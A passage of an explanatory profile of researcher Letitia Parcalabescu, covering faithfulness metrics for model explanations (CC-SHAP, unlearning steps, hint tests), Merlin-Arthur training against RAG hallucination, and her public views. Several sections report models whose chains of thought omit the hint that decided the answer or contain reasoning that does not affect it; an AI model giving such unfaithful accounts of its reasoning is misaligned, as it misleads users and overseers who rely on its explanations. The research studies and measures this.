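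They think the shift partly explains the negative CC-SHAP scores on VALSE, but it cannot be the main reason. On the photo questions, BakLLaVA's text share fell by 24 points, yet its CC-SHAP was still 0.22. On VALSE, LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna's text share fell by only about 4 points, and its CC-SHAP was negative.

According to Heidelberg University's *New Publication* (2025), the study found that most of these models are less self-consistent than text-only language models. The scores support this only in part. On the photo questions, mPLUG-Owl3 scored higher than any text-only model had on any task, and several base versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral had scored lower than all four image models. The tasks also differ, so the comparison is rough.

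The existing tests worked even worse on open questions. Tests that alter the chain of thought almost always gave scores of 0 or 100 percent, because almost any change in wording counts as a different answer. In one example, BakLLaVA first said a horse was "on the sidewalk". After the program inserted "trial and error" into the question, it answered "city intersection", which was more accurate. Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that anyone could say whether the model had been consistent.

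### Must an explanation use the same tokens?

CC-SHAP is based on the assumption that a faithful explanation draws on roughly the same input tokens as the answer, but in some ordinary cases it should draw on different ones. If someone asks whether the street in a photograph is wet, a few patches of shiny asphalt may be enough for the model to answer "yes". A good explanation might add that people are carrying umbrellas, which requires the model to use other patches. Such explanations could partly account for the shift toward the image that Parcalabescu and Frank find suspicious.

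Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. The answer is a letter, so the tokens that label the options may matter a lot for the answer but very little for the explanation. This might be why BakLLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna had positive scores on open questions and negative ones on VALSE, though Parcalabescu and Frank did not test this.

A high score can mislead too. A model might reject "Lobsters live in the mountains" only because "lobsters" and "mountains" seldom occur together in its training text, then explain that lobsters are marine animals. Both outputs depend on those two words, so CC-SHAP would be high even though the explanation leaves out the real reason. This makes the stability of CC-SHAP across repeated runs seem less reassuring, because a score that barely changes when the model writes a different explanation may depend more on the topic than on the reason given.

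Parcalabescu and Frank acknowledge that it is unclear how far the processes behind an answer and an explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful, and that they cannot say exactly how large the contributions of particular tokens should be. There is therefore no threshold above which a score is good. They also cannot show that a plain average, in which "the" counts as much as "mountains", is the best way to combine the tokens of an explanation. The score is most useful for comparing models on the same task or finding individual examples that deserve a closer look.

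### Known cases and changes inside the model

A direct way to check a metric is to test it on cases where the faithful explanation is known. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, create such cases by editing the facts a model has learned. If a model is edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and therefore answers that the tower is in Italy, an explanation that cites Rome should be faithful and one that cites Milan should not. A good metric scores the faithful explanation higher, which random guessing would do half the time.

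In the first version of *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, CC-SHAP did better than the other metrics for post-hoc explanations, though the others did poorly. Counterfactual edits scored zero throughout, presumably because both explanations often get the same result on a pass-or-fail test. On fact-checking, object counting and multi-step questions, CC-SHAP picked the faithful explanation between 47 and 60 percent of the time across both kinds of explanation. On analogies, it succeeded about 90 percent of the time with one model and about a third of the time with the other, but the edits for that task had often failed. In the final version, Zaman and Srivastava report that filler tokens did best overall and that continuous scores generally beat pass-or-fail ones. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank's choice of a continuous measure, but not the assumption that matching tokens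 identify a faithful explanation.

Other researchers change the model itself. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, adopt Parcalabescu and Frank's distinction. They justify it by noting that a model may still know and use a fact after the step containing it is deleted from the chain of thought. They therefore train the model to forget the content of one step at a time and ask the question again without a chain of thought. If the answer changes, the model needed the content of that step.

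Across four small models and four sets of questions, forgetting at least one step changed the answer in 22 to 71 percent of cases. The altered models kept about 95 percent or more of their answers to other questions, so the damage was fairly limited. Tutek and colleagues treat the result as a lower bound, since the forgetting may be incomplete or the model may have another way to reach the same answer. The method applies only where the model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The correlation between a step's effect and people's ratings of how well it supported the answer was only 0.15, which offers little support for judging faithfulness by reading the steps.

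In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) use activation patching, which means replacing some of a model's internal values during a run and observing the effect on the output. Both methods come closer than CC-SHAP to the lie detector that Parcalabescu and Frank asked for.

Researchers have also used better methods to re-examine what the older tests found. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, presented at ACL in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the biasing features test with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A". When a hint changed the answer, at least 80 percent of the chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then applied the unlearning method to these supposedly unfaithful chains. For one of the three models in the main experiments, at least half of the chains the method could assess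 contained a step that the model needed for its answer.

They conclude that many of the chains are incomplete rather than unfaithful. As further evidence, they had the models write many chains for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it came close to 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. Writing more chains made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares next to an option.

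The distinction is fair, but it does not help a user who sees a single chain of thought and never learns that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The unlearning method tests whether a model needs the steps it writes down, while the hint test checks whether it leaves out something decisive, so the same chain of thought can do well on one and badly on the other.

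## Work at Aleph Alpha and public views on reliable AI

Parcalabescu joined Aleph Alpha Research after finishing her doctorate in 2024, and by May 2025 she had co-authored a company paper. She works on training models there, whereas her doctoral work mostly examined models that other people had already trained. According to her author profile in the psychology magazine *In-Mind*, she trains reasoning models that are interpretable by design. She also curates and synthesizes data for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

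Parcalabescu's connection with Aleph Alpha goes back to 2021, when she and Anette Frank were at Heidelberg University and worked with the company's researchers on a vision-and-language model. In *MAGMA*, Eichenberg, Black and colleagues (2021) adapted an existing language model to take images as input. An image encoder turned each picture into vectors that the language model could process like words. The researchers left the language model's parameters unchanged and trained the encoder, along with small added layers called adapters, to predict the text accompanying each image.

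In September 2026, Aleph Alpha agreed to merge with the Canadian company Cohere in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The combined company will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin (Soltys, 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha to take on AI*). The Heidelberg office will concentrate on research, and the deal still needed regulatory approval when it was signed (CFi.CN, 2026, *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场*). In early October, Aleph Alpha released a language model called Kolibri under its own name (dpa-AFX, 2026, *Aleph Alpha*). Parcalabescu's role appears unchanged.

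### Training a model to rely on its documents

Aleph Alpha's customers are companies and public institutions, which often have questions about their own files. A common way to answer these is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program called a retriever finds documents that seem relevant and a language model writes an answer using those documents as input. But the model may still answer from memory or guess. *Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) presents a training method meant to prevent this. Parcalabescu is the last of its four authors and one of three credited with equal contributions.

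The method comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a verifier must accept true claims and resist arguments for false ones. Arthur, the verifier, is the language model in training. Merlin and Morgana are procedures that hide parts of the document, Merlin to make a correct answer as likely as possible and Morgana to make a wrong one as likely as possible. Arthur gets no indication of which one prepared the document.

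In an article on Aleph Alpha's website, also titled *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu gives the example of a supply contract. One clause sets a deadline of ten working days for reporting a defect, and another requires written notice. A buyer reports a defect by signed letter 15 working days after discovering it. Merlin keeps the deadline clause. Morgana hides it and keeps the clause about written notice, so a careless model answers that the notice is valid because the buyer sent a letter. Arthur should reply that the documents do not settle the question.

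The program finds the sentences that matter by hiding one at a time and recording how the probabilities of the correct answer and of a refusal change. A hidden sentence stays in the text, but the rest of the network cannot use it. Deiseroth and other researchers published this technique, AtMan, in 2023. It needs one run per sentence rather than one for every combination of sentences.

Merlin and Morgana then each hide the 60 percent of the document that best serves their purpose. Arthur answers the question using the full document, Merlin's version and Morgana's version. The training target is the correct answer for the full document and Merlin's version. For Morgana's version, the correct answer and a refusal count equally. Merlin's version makes up half of the training signal, and the other two a quarter each. Morgana creates unanswerable questions by hiding whatever Arthur currently relies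 on, so nobody has to write them.

### What the method guarantees

The guarantee depends on two error rates. Let ε_c be the share of questions that Arthur fails to answer correctly with Merlin's version, and ε_s the share that it answers wrongly with Morgana's. Deiseroth and colleagues count only questions that Arthur gets right with the full document, so that a poor model does not look like a poor explanation. They combine the two rates into one:

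ε = ε_c + ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s)

They then calculate how much information about the correct answer the selected text must contain:

score = 1 − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The score is measured in bits. One bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. If both error rates are 10 percent, ε is 0.2, H(ε) is 0.72 and the score is 0.28 bits. Parcalabescu calls this a grounding score. It is a lower bound, so the true figure may be higher.

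The calculation treats every answer as either right or wrong and assumes that both are equally common in the test data. Parcalabescu writes that such a number "applies to a single answer after the fact", but it describes average behavior over a set of test questions and cannot guarantee any particular answer. As she acknowledges, the score also does not show whether the document is true.

Deiseroth and colleagues tested three small models on three sets of questions. The table shows results for the largest, Qwen3-4B. Completeness is the share of questions the model answers correctly with Merlin's version, and soundness is the share it answers correctly or refuses to answer with Morgana's. All values except the score are percentages.

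| Questions | Training | Accuracy, full document | Completeness | Soundness | Grounding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | None | 46 | 97 | 92 | 0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Standard | 81 | 99 | 84 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Merlin-Arthur | 80 | 95 | 98 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | None | 44 | 94 | 39 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | Standard | 84 | 99 | 24 | 0 |
| HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 86 | 93 | 92 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | None | 37 | 98 | 91 | 0 |
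| TriviaQA | Standard | 62 | 98 | 92 | 0.17 |
| TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 62 | 100 | 85 | 0.55 |

The best evidence for the method comes from HotpotQA, a dataset with no unanswerable questions. Standard training on it made the model answer almost regardless of what the document contained. Merlin-Arthur training raised soundness from 24 to 92 percent without lowering accuracy. All the models were instructed to refuse when the document did not support an answer, so instructions alone were not enough.

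On TriviaQA, Merlin-Arthur training did not improve soundness over standard training for any of the three models. The table still shows a sharp rise in the score for Qwen3-4B, which is hard to explain. The formula, applied to the printed percentages, gives a drop from about 0.54 with standard training to about 0.44 with Merlin-Arthur training. The TriviaQA scores are therefore weaker evidence than the error rates.

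The score also depends on how good Morgana is at finding misleading text. Under the paper's definitions, a weak Morgana can make the score too high, although Parcalabescu writes that it can only make it too low. If Morgana in the earlier example produced wrong answers in 2 percent of cases instead of 10, the score would rise from 0.28 to 0.47 with the same model. In her article, Parcalabescu uses a stricter definition of soundness that counts only refusals. Under that definition, a Morgana that fails to hide the evidence lowers the score, because Arthur answers. But a Morgana that hides the evidence and leaves no misleading text would still make Arthur look more careful than it is. Parcalabescu reports that AtMan's choices agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which is some reassurance.

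Deiseroth and colleagues also used the altered documents to train a retriever. It ranked the right document first 2 to 11 percentage points more often than with ordinary training, although they had first weakened it to make any improvement visible.

### A test on German law

In August 2026 Aleph Alpha tried the method on the approval documents for a hydrogen pipeline near Lingen. Each of the 100 questions was about whether the facts in the file met a particular legal condition, and the file did not settle 22 of them. An internal 30-billion-parameter model, trained with a reinforcement-learning version of the method on very different data, recognized 20 of these unsettled cases. The same model without Merlin-Arthur training recognized 11. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each recognized 16, and Claude Opus 5 recognized 6.

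The Merlin-Arthur model gave 5 wrong verdicts, compared with 15 for Opus 4.8. Parcalabescu reports that Opus 4.8 was the most accurate overall. The company's model must therefore have declined at least ten questions whose answers were in the file. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong verdict does, and she says the training can be adjusted accordingly. Each system answered only once, and she describes the test as small and early.

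### Rewarding reasoning that affects the answer

Parcalabescu is also the last of four authors on *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026), a paper on chains of thought. It addresses the problem that a model can write out sensible reasoning that doesn't affect its answer. They want to reward saliency, the measurable effect of the reasoning tokens on the answer. They call saliency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, much as Parcalabescu and Frank had argued about self-consistency.

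Transformers assign each earlier token a weight, called attention, that determines how much it influences the processing of the current one. The program adds a negative number to the attention scores of every token in the chain of thought, which weakens the chain's influence. Then it adjusts these numbers over 200 steps to make the answer as likely as it was before, while keeping the model fixed. A token matters if its influence has to be restored to recover the answer.

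Artificially weakening a model's attention leaves the text intact, so it avoids the unusual input that masking produced in Parcalabescu's earlier measures. But it also puts the model in an unusual state, so the objection still partly applies.

Höth and colleagues write that the reward should be higher when more of the chain's influence has to be restored, but their printed formula does the reverse. It divides each token's final value by its starting value of −0.4 and averages the results, so a token that stays suppressed counts as 1 and a fully restored one as 0. Taken literally, the formula would favor reasoning that the answer does not need. The reversal is presumably a notation error.

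During training, the model makes eight attempts at each question. A wrong answer loses one point, and the saliency reward is added to the result. Attempts that score above the average of the eight become more likely in future. Höth and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters this way and compared it with one trained only for correct answers. In the table, a question counts as solved if at least one of four attempts was correct.

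| Questions | Training | Tokens per chain | Questions solved (%) | Numbers (% of tokens) | Common function words (% of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school math) | Correct answers only | 186.6 | 90.0 | 11.4 | 28.8 |
| GSM8K (school math) | With saliency | 104.4 | 89.6 | 16.8 | 21.6 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | Correct answers only | 240.0 | 78.5 | 2.4 | 38.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | With saliency | 129.5 | 78.6 | 2.9 | 37.5 |

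The chains became 44 to 46 percent shorter, and accuracy hardly changed. In math, the remaining text contained more numbers and fewer words such as "the". On MMLU, the mix of words stayed almost the same, so there is less reason to think the training mainly removed filler. A reward for brevity alone might have shortened the chains by a similar amount, but the main experiments do not include that comparison.

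The method is meant to make a model's reasoning more faithful, but Höth and colleagues have not yet tested whether it does. They also worry that the reward discourages phrases such as "Wait, let me rethink", which can mark the point where a model corrects a mistake, a step that a user would want to see.

### German data and fairer benchmarks

Parcalabescu's work on pre-training data addresses a shortage of good German text. In *Aleph-Alpha-GermanWeb*, Burns, Parcalabescu and colleagues (2025) built a public dataset of 628 billion words according to the abstract, though the dataset's three parts add up to 642 billion. They filtered web pages for quality and had a language model rephrase or summarize German texts, or turn them into questions and answers. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on each part separately, and all of them did better on German benchmarks than models trained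 on FineWeb2, a widely used web collection. The 8-billion-parameter models did better even when the researchers added sources such as Wikipedia to FineWeb2. About half of the new dataset is machine-written. According to Hartel and Dürr, writing for Aleph Alpha, rephrasing teaches a model the same facts in many forms but adds no new knowledge.

Parcalabescu is the last author of *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026), which addresses a different problem. A model fresh from pre-training may correctly answer "It is Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany, yet get no credit because the benchmark expects a special format. The paper's method puts ten trainable vectors in front of the question and leaves the model unchanged. Erkan writes in an article for Aleph Alpha that after about 80 training steps, models followed the format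 90 to 100 percent of the time, while the share of answers with the right content stayed flat. Across seven models, the resulting scores also predicted the models' ranking after full training better than scores from ordinary prompts did. Developers can therefore compare early versions without finishing each one, provided that the benchmark comes with training examples.

### Public views

Parcalabescu publicly argues that models should learn to answer "I don't know" when they have no reliable answer. She told Mariani that recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge is "value-creating". If a system is right nine times out of ten but doesn't indicate which answer is wrong, somebody has to check all ten. If it reliably marks the questions it can't answer, people can trust the answers it does give, even if it answers only a minority of the questions. She accepts imperfect drafts for everyday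 emails, but not in safety-critical work. The German law test shows the difficulty in practice, since a model that refuses more often also refuses some questions it could have answered.

Parcalabescu partly disagrees with people who call neural networks black boxes. She considers networks more transparent than anything biologists can study, because researchers can inspect every number in a network and repeat an experiment under identical conditions. A mouse that has been given an apple will remember it, so the same experiment can't be repeated identically. She still calls networks "impenetrable" because they are "a pile of linear algebra" with an enormous quantity of numbers. In her own research, too, full access to a model has not been enough to establish whether its explanations are faithful.

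She attributes some of language models' odd behavior to the people who wrote their training data: "We're looking at a mirror of our own behavior". People disagree with each other and sometimes talk nonsense, so a model trained on their writing might repeat a common error. This doesn't fully explain confident guessing, which she blames elsewhere on training and benchmarks that give no credit for admitting ignorance.

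Parcalabescu also argues for technical independence, or "sovereignty", which she defines as being able to do without AI offerings from other countries. Political changes can affect whom people want to share data with, and someone may later abuse data that seemed harmless to share. Aleph Alpha sells this independence to European customers, so her view coincides with her employer's interests. Cohere (2026) now advertises the merged company as a "transatlantic sovereign AI solution", which stretches the idea beyond a single country or continent.

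She can imagine private users moving toward models that run on their own machines. When she uses chatbots herself, she says, "I never put in what I would consider a secret", and her rule is not to tell a chatbot anything she would not tell a person.

In her article for Aleph Alpha, Parcalabescu writes that people who have to justify a decision to an auditor, a regulator or a court need measurements of how a system uses its documents as well as a description of how its developers built it. Neither the article nor Mariani's profile includes her views on catastrophic risks from AI or on how governments should regulate AI.
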